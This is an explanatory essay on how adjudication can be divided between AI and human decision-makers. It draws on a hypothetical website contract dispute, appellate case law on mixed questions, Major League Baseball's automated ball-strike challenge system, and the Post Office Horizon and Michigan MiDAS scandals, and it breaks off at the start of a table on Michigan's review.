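# Dividing Adjudication Between AI and People: Machine Fact-Finding, Human Rulings and the Choice of Mode

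## What an adjudicator does, and how the work can be divided

Adjudication means deciding a dispute, or one person's legal position, by applying rules to facts. Adjudicators include judges, arbitrators whom the parties to a contract appoint to decide in a court's place, officials who rule on benefits claims, and online marketplace staff who settle disputes between buyers and sellers. The work has two main parts. Fact-finding means deciding what happened, from evidence that may be incomplete or contested. Ruling means applying the rules to those facts and ordering a result, such as a payment or the dismissal of a claim.

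Software can now do some of this work, and in some schemes all of it. Many of the newer systems use large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can read a case file and write a decision. The mode of a case is the way the work is divided, which can be human-only, AI-only or hybrid. In a hybrid, AI does part of the adjudicator's work and a person does another part. Hybrids differ widely. For example, the person may rule on facts that a machine has found, or may only sign a decision that a machine has drafted. Telling hybrids apart therefore requires knowing the parts of an adjudicator's work.

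Writers have divided an adjudicator's work into different numbers of steps. Block (1980), in *Decisional thinking*, a report by labour arbitrators on their own craft, split it into evaluating the factual record and establishing the applicable rule or contract criterion. *Algorithms in Judicial Environments*, which sorts court software by the stage of the decision it serves, splits it into assessing the facts, indicating the applicable law, and deciding. A finer division is more useful here, since a machine can take over one small step without taking over the steps around it. An adjudicator collects evidence, finds the primary facts, draws inferences from them, interprets the rule, applies it, chooses a remedy and gives reasons.

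### A $4,000 dispute over a website

Suppose a bakery owner pays a freelance developer $4,000 in advance for a website with an order form. Under their contract, the developer must deliver by uploading the finished files to the bakery's server by 1 March, each day of delay costs him $50, and the site must be of "professional quality". The files arrive late. The order form works on a desktop computer but loses some orders sent from phones. The owner wants her $4,000 back, and the developer says he owes her nothing. They agree to a documents-only case, which an adjudicator decides on written submissions and exhibits, without live witnesses.

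The adjudicator starts with the evidence: the contract, the server's log, three weeks of messages and some complaints from customers. There is no copy of the site from the day of the upload, and the owner's nephew has changed the code since, so an adjudicator who overlooks that gap may judge the nephew's work. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) describes SPEC, a system for deciding unemployment-insurance claims that makes looking for gaps a separate task. One component of SPEC copies the relevant passages of the official adjudication guides word for word and may not draw conclusions. A software agent then turns those passages into a checklist of the information that a decision needs. Another agent compares each item with the facts of the case and lists what is missing, and a supervisory review follows. The agents treat the stated facts as established and ask for no outside verification,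 so a system of this design could detect that the old copy of the site is missing but not that a log was forged.

SPEC begins with the rules and then turns to the facts, and human adjudicators do much the same. The time of the upload matters only because the contract has a clause on delay. Whoever collects the evidence therefore already has some view of the law, and a machine that starts from the wrong rule can return accurate facts that do not help decide the case.

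Primary facts are things that someone saw or a device recorded. Examples are the log entry for the upload at 23:40 on 9 March, the owner's message of 26 February that there was "no rush on the photo page", and test results showing which phones lose orders. Inferences are conclusions drawn from those facts. The first complaint came on 10 March, before the nephew's first edit on 14 March, so the developer is more likely than the nephew to have caused the fault in the form. The developer took "no rush" to release him from the deadline for the whole site, but the owner asked on 3 March where her website was, which suggests that she had meant only the photo page. Either inference could be wrong even if all the dates are right. A reader can check it only if the adjudicator sets out the dates and explains how they lead to the conclusion.

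The adjudicator next has to interpret the rule. "Professional quality" could mean what a competent developer usually delivers for $4,000. It could also mean a site fit for the business that ordered it, and this bakery takes most of its orders from phones. Logs and messages can't settle which reading is right unless the parties discussed it. The adjudicator chooses a reading and then applies it to the site.

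The adjudicator must also choose a remedy. Compensation for the delay takes only arithmetic, since eight days at $50 a day is $400. For the faulty form, the adjudicator might order a full refund, a repair or a price reduction. If the adjudicator deducts the $600 cost of a repair, the owner gets $1,000 back in total and the developer keeps $3,000. *DRAssist* (2025) presents a system that helps human arbitrators and adjudicators at each stage of a dispute, and it lists resolving both sides' demands as a separate step. This is sensible because a finding that the developer broke the contract doesn't determine the amount owed.

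Finally, the adjudicator gives reasons. The loser needs them to understand the result and decide whether to appeal, and an appeal body needs them to find any mistake. Reasons serve neither purpose if the adjudicator actually reached the result on other grounds. Human adjudicators do this too, but the risk is harder to judge from a language model's written reasons, because the model could write a fluent justification for either side of the bakery's case.

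Some steps suit a machine better than others. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes "neuro-symbolic" systems, in which a language model extracts facts and rules from text and a conventional rule-based program computes the answer. These systems work well in narrow, well-defined areas such as sentencing guidelines, but they handle the ambiguity of general legal reasoning poorly unless people write extensive sets of rules for them. Such a system is suited to calculating the deduction for delay but not to applying the standard of quality, at least until someone has spelled out what "professional" requires.

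### Questions of fact, of law, and of both

Lawyers have terms for this difference, which the Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Southam* (1997). Questions of law are about what the correct legal test is, questions of fact are about what took place between the parties, and questions of mixed law and fact are about whether the facts satisfy the test.

When the files reached the bakery's server is a question of fact that can be separated cleanly from the ruling, because the contract defines delivery as an upload to that server. A person could take the answer "9 March, 23:40" from a machine and still decide everything that the contract leaves open. But if the contract had said only "deliver by 1 March", and the developer had put the site on a private test address on 28 February, nobody could say when he delivered without first deciding whether a test copy counts, which is a question about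 the meaning of the contract. How far fact-finding can be separated from the ruling therefore depends on the drafting as well as on the evidence.

Finding facts and applying a standard are almost inseparable when the question is whether the work was professional. The answer depends on facts about the form, the phones and the trade, but also on a standard of professionalism, and calling the work "professional" already applies that standard.

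Courts meet such mixed questions mostly on appeal, when they must decide how far to trust the lower court. In the United States, an appeal court considers questions of law afresh (*de novo*) but leaves findings of fact alone unless they are clearly wrong. In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), the US Supreme Court had to decide which standard applied to a mixed question. Lakeridge, a company in bankruptcy, needed a creditor who was not an "insider" to consent to its reorganisation plan. Its owner held a $2.76 million claim against it but, as an insider, could not give that consent. A board member of the owner therefore sold the claim for $5,000 to a retired surgeon with whom she was in a romantic relationship, and he consented. U.S. Bank, to which Lakeridge owed more than $10 million, objected that the sale was not at arm's length, meaning as if between strangers. The bankruptcy court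 disagreed, finding that the surgeon had made a speculative investment after adequate checks and noting that the couple kept separate homes and finances.

All the justices agreed that this conclusion deserved deference. Justice Kagan asked whether answering the question was mainly legal or mainly factual work, and which court was better placed to do it. The meaning of "arm's length" was already well known, so hardly any legal work remained, and she called the question "about as factual sounding as any mixed question gets". She concluded that the court that had heard the witnesses and other evidence should answer it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by three colleagues, cautioned that the Court had taken the legal test as given, and that a different test might have called for a different balance of legal and factual work.

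Her point also applies to the bakery. If "professional" means whatever developers commonly deliver at that price, most of the work is factual, and comparing the site with a few hundred similar ones would largely answer the question. If it means what this customer could reasonably expect, the adjudicator has to decide what is reasonable, which comparison can't settle. The choice of test comes before the division of labour and partly determines it.

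*Lakeridge*, though not about machines, shows that calling something a fact settles who has the last word on it. If a scheme has AI find the facts and a person rule, a machine finding that "the site was below professional quality" leaves the person little to rule on except the sum. It would be better to ask the machine which phones failed, how many orders went missing and how comparable sites perform, and to let the person decide whether the site was below professional quality.

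The reason for deference also doesn't transfer easily to a machine. The bankruptcy court received deference because it had heard the witnesses and knew the record best. In a documents-only case there are no witnesses, and the person who rules can open the same log as the machine. The machine has an advantage only when the record is too long for a person to read, which is also when the person is least able to catch its mistakes.

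The familiar precedent for splitting the work is the jury trial, where the judge supplies the law and the jury does more than the fact-finding people usually describe. *United States v. Gaudin* (1995) concerned whether a defendant's statement to a federal agency had been material to the agency's decision. The government argued that a jury had to decide only the factual components of a crime's elements. The US Supreme Court found no support for this in earlier cases and said that a jury must also apply the law to the facts and draw the conclusion of guilt or innocence. It noted that juries had typically decided mixed questions like materiality.

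So the precedent supports dividing adjudication, but less than it seems to. If an AI system took over the jury's role, it would decide whether the website was professional, and the human judge would only explain what the word means. The special verdict in American civil trials is a closer model. Under Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may ask the jury for written findings on each issue of fact and then apply the law to those findings. But someone must still phrase the questions, and a question about "professional quality" would again mix fact with law.

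### Five modes

The steps can go to machine or person in many combinations. Five of them cover most of the systems and proposals in circulation.

| Mode | Who can correct a factual error | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | The adjudicator before ruling; an appeal body afterwards, often with deference to the first finding | The adjudicator and the institution that appointed them |
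| AI finds the facts and a person rules | The person who rules, if they have the evidence and the power to depart from the findings; an appeal body afterwards | The person, for the ruling; for the findings, the institution that chose the system, unless the rules place that duty on the person too |
| AI drafts the whole decision and a person signs | The person who signs, if they check the draft against the record; an appeal body afterwards | The person who signs |
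| AI decides and a person hears appeals | The person on appeal, but only in cases that a party brings | The institution that runs the system; the person, for appeals |
| AI-only | Nobody within the scheme, unless the system itself reconsiders; a court from outside, where the law allows it to set aside (annul) the decision | The institution or company that runs the system |

The power to correct an error is of little use to someone who cannot see it. Suppose that the machine reads the date of the upload, written 9/3 in the log, as 3 September rather than 9 March. The delay grows to 186 days and the deduction to $9,300, more than twice the price of the website, so anyone who rules on the case will notice. Now suppose that the machine instead mistakes the time zone and moves the upload past midnight to 10 March. The developer loses another $50, but the finding looks plausible. The person ruling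 on the case can catch this error only if they receive the log along with the page of findings and check the date against it.

When AI drafts the whole decision, a particular worry is whether the person who signs it will check it. Facts, inferences and ruling arrive in one finished text, and a real check means redoing much of the work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes such a check less likely, and researchers have measured it in experiments. The person who signs is still answerable for the decision. The European Union's AI Act requires institutions that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers what happens when courts give that duty to the judges who use the systems, so that a judge reviews each output and chooses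 to override, disregard or defer to it. The judge is then responsible for overseeing the tool as well as for the judgment.

An appeal to a person protects only those who use it. Hardly anyone will appeal over $50, so small, plausible errors would go uncorrected, however many cases they affect. Appeals also let courts settle the law for later cases. *The Standard Model of Judging* contrasts the trial judge, who looks back at one dispute and makes the best sense of existing authorities, with the supreme court justice, whose task includes declaring the law for the future, sometimes at the expense of an ideally just result in the case at hand. If a machine decides first and people hear only appeals, people still declare the law, but they see only the disputes that somebody thought worth appealing.

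An institution that offers more than one mode needs a routing rule, which is fixed in advance and assigns each case to a mode. The rule could depend on the value at stake, which is what the parties stand to gain or lose, in money or in other interests such as liberty or livelihood. It could depend on novelty, the degree to which a case raises a legal question or a pattern of facts that earlier decisions do not settle. It could also depend on a request for a particular mode. A party could make the request before the decision or as an appeal from it, or the request could come from a principal, the person or organisation that a human or AI agent acts for and that the outcome binds.

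## Machine measurement and human umpires in Major League Baseball

In Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in the United States and Canada, a player can ask for one kind of decision to be moved from a person to a machine. When a pitcher throws the ball and the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate decides whether it went through the strike zone, an area above the plate that reaches roughly from the batter's knees to the middle of his torso. The pitch is a strike if it went through the zone and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. Under the automated ball-strike (ABS) challenge system, in regular-season use since 2026, the umpire still makes all these calls, but a player who disagrees with one can have a camera system check it. The league tested the system for years and counts every challenge, so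 its effects are unusually well known.

### How the cameras and the zone work

Twelve cameras around the field track each pitch, according to MLB (2025). They come from Hawk-Eye, whose systems also judge line calls in tennis. Software compares the ball's position with an upright rectangle over the middle of home plate. The rectangle is 17 inches wide, the same as the plate. Its bottom edge is at 27% of the batter's height and its top edge at 53.5%, so for a six-foot batter it extends from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. The pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle.

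A batter could gain by understating his height, because a shorter batter has a smaller strike zone. Independent testers therefore measure batters standing straight, and a research institute confirms the results by biomechanical analysis, according to the league's guide for fans, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026). MLB certifies each player's height before he may appear in a game, so it is not open to dispute during play.

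People at the league also had to make rules about what the machine should measure. The official rules describe the strike zone as a three-dimensional box, but when MLB tested one, curving pitches that only nicked an edge counted as strikes. With a flat zone at the front of the plate, slow curveballs that landed in the dirt counted as strikes. In Triple-A, the highest level of the minor leagues, MLB began in 2022 with a zone 19 inches wide, and strikeouts surged, according to Baseball America's *Triple-A Pitch Data Shows Robo Ump Strike Zone Didn’t Work As Hoped* (2024). MLB narrowed the zone to 17 inches in 2023, tried setting its top and bottom by each batter's stance that September, and went back to using a percentage of the batter's height in 2024. Human umpires typically judge the zone by stance, so a batter who crouches low now has a larger zone than he is used to, according to The Philadelphia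 Inquirer (2026).

### Which calls stay with the umpire

The cameras determine only whether a pitch touched the strike zone. Umpires decide whether a runner reached a base before the ball did, and if a club contests that call, other umpires review the video. The plate umpire also decides what happens to the runners when a ball or strike call is reversed. Suppose a runner is stealing a base when the umpire calls ball four, and the catcher stops playing because he thinks the batter has walked. If the machine then shows a strike, the umpire may send the runner back, according to ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season* (2026). The umpire must first judge why the catcher stopped, which the cameras do not measure.

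Umpires also decide checked swings, in which a batter starts to swing and tries to stop. If he went too far, the pitch is a strike wherever it passed. The official rules do not define how far is too far, as KSL's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts* (2026) explains, so MLB wrote a definition for an experiment in the Pacific Coast League, one of the two Triple-A leagues. A batter had swung if the angle between the head and the handle of the bat exceeded 45 degrees. Batters could appeal to the machine and won 55.5% of their appeals. The share of swings that missed the ball fell from 25.3% to 24.1%. In the other Triple-A league, where umpires applied the same definition without machine appeals, the share fell only from 23% to 22.9%. This suggests the appeals had more effect than the new wording, although the leagues may differ in other ways. Brandon Gomes, general manager of the Los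 Angeles Dodgers, thought the definition might let batters off too easily and need a slight change. The choice of angle depends on how people want the game to work, so better cameras would not settle it.

### A challenge, step by step

Each team starts a game with two challenges. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and he must tap his cap or helmet within about two seconds, without help from teammates or coaches. MLB delays its live pitch data so that nobody can use it to tell him whether the call was right. The umpire refuses a challenge that comes late or with outside help, but the team does not lose that challenge. If the challenge is allowed, the scoreboard shows an animation of the pitch and the zone. The call changes and the team keeps its challenge if the machine's measurement differs from the call; otherwise, the team loses the challenge. A team that has lost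 both cannot challenge again in the first nine innings, but it receives one at the start of any extra inning if it has none left.

A 2026 playoff game between Philadelphia and Atlanta ended with a challenge, according to Fox Sports' *What Is MLB's ABS Challenge System* (2026). Atlanta had the tying and winning runners on base with two out in the tenth inning when the umpire called a pitch to Dominic Smith a ball. Philadelphia challenged, and the machine showed that the pitch was a strike, Smith's third, which made him the final out.

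The umpire had no say in that result. NBC Sports explains that the call must follow the animation, whatever he had called before. The umpire decides first and the machine settles appeals, which reverses the mode in which AI decides and a person hears appeals. It also differs from the mode in which a person rules on a machine's finding, because here the machine is final on the measured question. If the cameras fail to track a pitch, the umpire's call stands, but this happened on only four of 88,534 pitches in the spring of 2025.

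The system differs from the appellate court to which Sports Illustrated likened it, because appellate courts defer to findings of fact, whereas the umpire's call has no effect on the machine's result. The people who review baseball's other plays on video work more like an appellate court. They need clear and convincing evidence to reverse a call, and in 2026 they let 28.4% of challenged calls stand because they lacked it.

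### Why the machine does not call every pitch

MLB also tested "full ABS", in which the machine called every pitch and the umpire announced the call he heard through an earpiece. In 2023 and the first part of 2024, Triple-A clubs played the first three games of each series under full ABS and the last three under the challenge system. Because the same clubs met in the same week, the two systems can be compared fairly well, although MLB did not assign the games at random. Baseball America compiled the results.

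| | Full ABS, 2023 | Challenges, 2023 | Full ABS, 2024 | Challenges, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes, as a share of pitches | 60.57% | 62.40% | 61.37% | 61.96% |
| Batters who walked | 12.30% | 10.45% | 11.78% | 11.01% |
| Batters who struck out | 22.61% | 23.87% | 22.81% | 23.39% |
| Earned runs per nine innings | 5.18 | 4.73 | 5.21 | 4.86 |

These differences arose because the machine applied its rectangular zone exactly, while human umpires call a rounder zone that favors pitchers. Pitchers had learned to aim at the edges of the human zone, and under full ABS they lost those strikes. For 2024, MLB raised the top of the machine's zone from 51% of the batter's height to 53.5%, according to TribLive, and the gap in walk rates shrank from 1.85 percentage points to 0.77. Automating any rule could cause the same problem, because exact enforcement changes outcomes wherever people have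 been applying the rule loosely.

Players and staff wanted the machine available but did not want it to make every call. In a May 2023 survey of Triple-A players and coaches, 60% preferred the challenge system, 24% umpires alone and 16% full ABS. ESPN's *ABS challenge system set to fully be used in Triple-A* describes a June 2024 league memo in which the figures for team personnel were 61%, 28% and 11%. Fans ranked the options in the same order, at 47%, 30% and 23%. Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025) reports another internal poll, in which only 8% of Triple-A players and field staff chose full ABS. In spring 2025, however, 69% of the fans MLB surveyed favoured full ABS and 31% human umpires, though that question apparently left out the challenge system.

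A committee of six owners, four players and one umpire approved the challenge system in September 2025. Rob Manfred, the league's commissioner, called the players' preference "a key factor". The league also disliked the extra walks that full ABS produced, which slowed games. Full ABS would also have ended "framing", the catcher's skill of receiving a pitch so that it looks like a strike, which players generally wanted to keep. That last reason does not apply to law, because a court could hardly defend a procedure on the ground that it preserved advocates' skill at making weak evidence look strong.

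### What happened in 2025 and 2026

MLB tried the system in 288 major-league spring training games in 2025, and then throughout the 2026 regular season. Players made 10,557 challenges during that regular season, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*.

| | Spring training 2025 | Regular season 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges per game | 4.1 | 4.35 |
| Success rate, all challenges | 52.2% | 54% |
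| Catchers | 56% | 59% |
| Batters | 50% | 49% |
| Pitchers | 41% | 40% |
| Innings one to three | 60% | 61% |
| Ninth inning | 46% | 40% |

In the spring games, a challenge took 13.8 seconds on average, and challenges added about 57 seconds in total to a game. Video review by people took 1 minute and 25 seconds per challenge in 2026.

Catchers have the most success with challenges because they sit directly behind the plate, while the pitcher is more than 50 feet away and often still moving, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. Three weeks into the 2026 season, players had challenged only 2.6% of ball and strike calls, and they picked the ones they thought were mistakes, so the success rate does not mean that umpires get half their calls wrong.

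### What a limited stock of challenges does

A player considering a challenge has to weigh this call against later ones. Let *p* be the chance that the umpire was wrong, *V* the value of reversing the call, and *C* the value to the team of keeping the challenge for later. The team gains *V* and keeps the challenge if the player is right, and loses *C* if he is wrong. A challenge is therefore worth making when *pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*). If the call matters as much as the saved challenge, he should be more than 50% sure that the umpire was wrong. If it matters three times as much, he only needs to be more than 25% sure. Walt Weiss, Atlanta's manager, gave his players the same advice, telling them "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have".

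A saved challenge is worth less as the game nears its end, so players should challenge more doubtful calls in the late innings, and in 2026 they did. The first three innings averaged 1,005 challenges each over the season, and 61% succeeded. The ninth had 1,366, even though many games end halfway through it, and only 40% succeeded. If challenges were unlimited, *C* would be zero and a player would lose nothing by contesting every close call that went against him. MLB saw part of this effect in the minor leagues, where games with three challenges per team averaged 5.8 challenges and games with two averaged 3.9.

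The limited stock of challenges keeps the number of reviews down but leaves mistakes uncorrected. Bryce Harper of Philadelphia successfully challenged 66% of the wrong calls that he could have overturned as a batter in 2026, the highest share of any hitter according to Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site. The rest stood even though he had a challenge available. The system also favors those who use challenges well. Over the season Cincinnati gained an estimated 16.8 runs from challenges and Cleveland lost 13.4. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to bat 686 times without making a challenge.

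A baseball team can save a challenge for later because it faces dozens of adverse calls in a game. Someone with one claim before a tribunal has no later ruling to challenge, so the tribunal would have to discourage challenges in some other way, such as by charging a fee. A limited stock of challenges would better suit an insurer or online marketplace with thousands of cases, but its opponents would mostly be people with one case each.

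### Why baseball is an easy case

A pitch is a physical event, and the league records it with its own cameras under much the same conditions in every major-league park. The rule is exact, so once the software has located the ball there is nothing left to interpret, such as the pitcher's intent or whether the pitch was reasonable. People can still resent very fine measurements. Umpires do not like losing a call by less than a tenth of an inch, according to the Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto, but under the rule that miss counts like any other.

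In the bakery dispute, a machine can measure the time of the upload, as it can the location of a pitch. The meaning of "no rush on the photo page" is different, because both sides accept the words and disagree about what they show. The parties could have defined "professional quality" in advance as an order form that works on 95% of phones, much as MLB defined a swing as 45 degrees, and a machine could then have tested it. But they would have had to agree on the number before either of them knew who would gain from it. Baseball clubs accept the strike zone before the season starts, and each club both bats and pitches under it.

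The league also has no stake in which club wins, so both sides can accept its cameras as neutral. Legal adjudicators often must rely on records that one of the parties produced, such as a company's accounts or an agency's database, and the accuracy of those records may be what is in dispute.

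## Unchecked machine findings in the Post Office and Michigan fraud cases

The Post Office in the United Kingdom prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches, using records from its accounting system, Horizon, as evidence that they had taken money. In the American state of Michigan, a program called MiDAS accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of benefit fraud between 2013 and 2015. In both cases a machine found the facts, though neither system used a language model. Human courts ruled on the Post Office cases, relying on Horizon's figures, but in Michigan a person often looked at a case only if the accused appealed.

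### How Horizon produced shortfalls

Subpostmasters run local post offices, often inside their own shops. From 2000 they had to use Horizon, a computer system from the technology company Fujitsu. It recorded every transaction at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021). The subpostmaster declared the branch's cash every day and sent the Post Office a statement at the end of each trading period. If the branch held less than Horizon's figure, it had a shortfall.

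The cash in the drawer is a primary fact because someone can count it, but the shortfall is an inference that holds only if every transaction in the record took place. Around 2000, subpostmasters reported "phantom sales" to Fujitsu. If Horizon recorded a £50 sale that no customer had made, the till would appear £50 short although nobody had taken anything. Royal Mail's engineers went to one branch and saw phantom transactions, but Fujitsu still blamed the operators.

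Horizon had no function for disputing a figure. A subpostmaster could call a helpline, but the Post Office treated even a challenged shortfall as a debt that the subpostmaster had to pay at once or out of future income. The branch could not start a new trading period until the subpostmaster had completed the statement for the old one. Some subpostmasters covered shortfalls with their own money or borrowed. Others entered false figures to make the accounts balance, which is the crime of false accounting.

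Seema Misra, who took over a branch in 2005, said discrepancies appeared every day of her training there, while the trainer watched each transaction. In the second week, the trainer called the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £200 and followed its instructions, and the shortfall doubled. The Post Office said it had no record of the call.

### From a shortfall to a conviction

Most prosecutions began when the Post Office's auditors found a shortfall. The Post Office claimed to have lost the money, and it also investigated the loss and prosecuted the suspect itself, as a private prosecutor. In the cases where the Court of Appeal later overturned the conviction, the Post Office had no independent evidence that any cash was missing.

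Josephine Hamilton's case shows how a court could convict without examining the figures. She called Horizon's help desk 26 times between October 2003 and June 2006. The Post Office's investigator reported no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with theft and 14 counts of false accounting. In 2007 she pleaded guilty to false accounting. The Post Office agreed not to pursue the theft charge if she repaid £36,644.89 and did not blame the computer. The judge gave her a 12-month community sentence.

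A guilty plea usually ends the inquiry into the facts, so the judge in a case like Hamilton's did not have to decide whether the money had gone missing. Many other subpostmasters pleaded guilty. The Court of Appeal thought their lawyers had probably warned them that prison was likely, and that many may have felt they had no real alternative.

Each conviction also made the next easier to obtain. When members of the Post Office's board asked in January 2012 about press criticism of Horizon, they were told that the Post Office had won every criminal prosecution in which it had relied on the system's integrity. Those wins showed only that earlier defendants had also failed to prove a fault in Horizon.

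Post Office staff faced over 900 wrongful prosecutions, according to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025). Courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. Both figures come from the legal press, not an official count.

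### The presumption that the computer was working

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer-produced document as evidence in an English court to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's contents. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, in 1997 recommended repealing the section. Since 2000, the courts have instead presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

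The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that to meet this burden, a defendant has to show only that the software may have malfunctioned. The party relying on the evidence must then prove that the software worked. But a subpostmaster could not show even a possible malfunction without some sign of a fault, and Horizon did not alert its users to bugs. Paul Marshall, whose argument the Solicitors Journal summarises, thinks the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are visible to the operator and result from what the operator typed in. The Post Office had argued for the change when the Commission consulted on it.

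Fujitsu held the evidence that could have rebutted the presumption. Its audit data recorded every keystroke in a branch, and its error logs described faults that subpostmasters had reported and Fujitsu staff had investigated. The Post Office had a contractual right to both. When Misra's lawyers asked for Horizon data in 2009, Post Office staff objected to the cost, because the contract with Fujitsu limited the number of requests each year. The Court of Appeal knew of no case among the 42 before it in which the Post Office had disclosed the error logs.

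Even a subpostmaster who could see the branch's transactions might not have found the fault, because Fujitsu could insert a transaction into the branch's accounts without telling them, and the entry would look like the subpostmaster's own.

Prosecutors in England must hand over material that might undermine their own case, so defendants should not have had to rely entirely on what they could discover themselves. The Post Office knew of problems with Horizon but did not disclose them. In August 2010 one of its managers warned in a report that it would have to disclose any independent review to the courts, and that any sign of doubt about Horizon would halt all its prosecutions. It commissioned no review until 2012. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised it to collect all known faults in one place so that it could disclose them. He soon heard that someone had ordered staff to shred the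 minutes of the meetings set up for that purpose.

Section 69 alone would probably not have saved the defendants. A Fujitsu employee was already providing statements that Horizon recorded data accurately, and a court might have accepted them as proof under the old rule. Clarke advised that this employee had known of at least two bugs and had not mentioned them. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether any witness had lied. Still, section 69 would have required the Post Office to support its figures in every contested trial, even when the defendant did not know to question them.

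### How the convictions fell

The faults came to light when about 580 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together and obtained internal documents that no single defendant had seen. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability in the High Court case *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6)* (2019). He found 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had lasting effects on those accounts. He called the version used until 2010 "not remotely robust" and found its successor slightly better, but still not reliable enough to justify the Post Office's confidence until 2017. He also said the Post Office should have consulted the audit data whenever it disagreed with a subpostmaster about a branch's accounts. It had instead used summary management data, which he found confusing and sometimes wrong.

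The Post Office could have told defendants about a bug described in a 2010 note, which staff of both companies discussed at a meeting. The bug caused a mismatch between receipts and payments in about 40 branches, which did not know about it. The note set out three ways to correct their accounts and the risks of each, including the risk that branches would learn that Horizon could lose data. It also warned of a possible effect on court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures.

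In *Hamilton*, 42 people asked the Court of Appeal to overturn convictions dating from 2003 to 2013. They argued that they could not have had a fair trial, and that the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. The Post Office conceded the first point in 39 cases and the second in four. The court accepted both points in all 39. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a figure from an unreliable system as a definite loss and leaving the accused to show that no loss had occurred.

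The other three appeals failed, as the Court of Appeal (2021) noted in a later judgment. The Post Office had argued that those prosecutions did not depend on Horizon's data. A faulty machine finding therefore did not invalidate every conviction in which it appeared, and the court had to consider the other evidence in each case.

Most of the convicted subpostmasters were not part of *Hamilton*. In 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. The Solicitors Journal calls this unprecedented.

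### Where reform of the presumption stands

In May 2022 the government had no plans to review the presumption, because it applied widely and a defendant could rebut it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022). In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it. The consultation closed that April, and the ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses. The presumption still appeared to be in force in October 2026.

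The ministry proposed to reform only the treatment of evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program. It would exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, because computer evidence features in huge numbers of prosecutions, including those for driving offences, and proving each device reliable would take time. But the line is hard to draw, because a breathalyser also calculates its reading from a sensor, and Horizon both recorded keystrokes and generated a shortfall from them.

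AI raises a further difficulty. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated, because many newer systems produce results that are only probable. A properly working accounting program should give the right total, but a system that estimates the likelihood of fraud can work as designed and still be wrong about the person in court. Proof that such a system was working would therefore be much weaker evidence that its result was right.

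Changing the presumption would also not solve the disclosure problem. The ministry cautioned that new rules of evidence would not deal with a prosecutor who deliberately withholds documents, according to Legal Cheek.

The Post Office was still contesting appeals against convictions linked to Capture, an accounting program that preceded Horizon. Flinders reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that in May 2026 the Post Office's chairman said other evidence might support the convictions and it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture. An official advisory board considered the Post Office's opposition to the appeals a blatant conflict of interest.

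### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. The system decided cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

Many of the errors came from comparing records that covered different periods. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, while people claimed benefits for particular weeks. The agency averaged the wages over the whole quarter, including weeks when the person had not worked. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer correctly reports $6,500. Dividing that by 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $4,000 of wages during the eight weeks she was out of work, even though both records are accurate.

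Fraud also requires intent. A mismatch in wage records may be good evidence that a claimant was overpaid, but it is weak evidence of intent, because someone who misreads a form may be overpaid without meaning to deceive anyone. When the agency later reviewed the cases, it asked first whether the claimant had been overpaid and then whether the claimant had tried to commit fraud. In most of the findings that it reversed, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

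A claimant could appeal to an administrative law judge, so in this scheme a machine decided and a person heard appeals. That protection failed if the claimant did not learn of the accusation in time. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had not given proper notice in 2014 to people whom MiDAS accused, which prevented them from filing timely appeals. If nobody appealed, the fraud finding stood, so silence had the same effect as an admission, even when the claimant had never learned of the accusation.

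Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from this period, and in another 62,784 the person did not appeal, so only about 7% of the findings reached a human judge by this route. The fraud finding stood in only 8% of appeals, according to the auditor's figures that Open Minds reports. As with baseball challenges, the success rate of appeals cannot be applied to the decisions that nobody contested.

### What Michigan's review found

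The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and gave the work to trained staff. It then reviewed the old findings in stages, and the two best-known error rates, 93% and 44%, come from different stages.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
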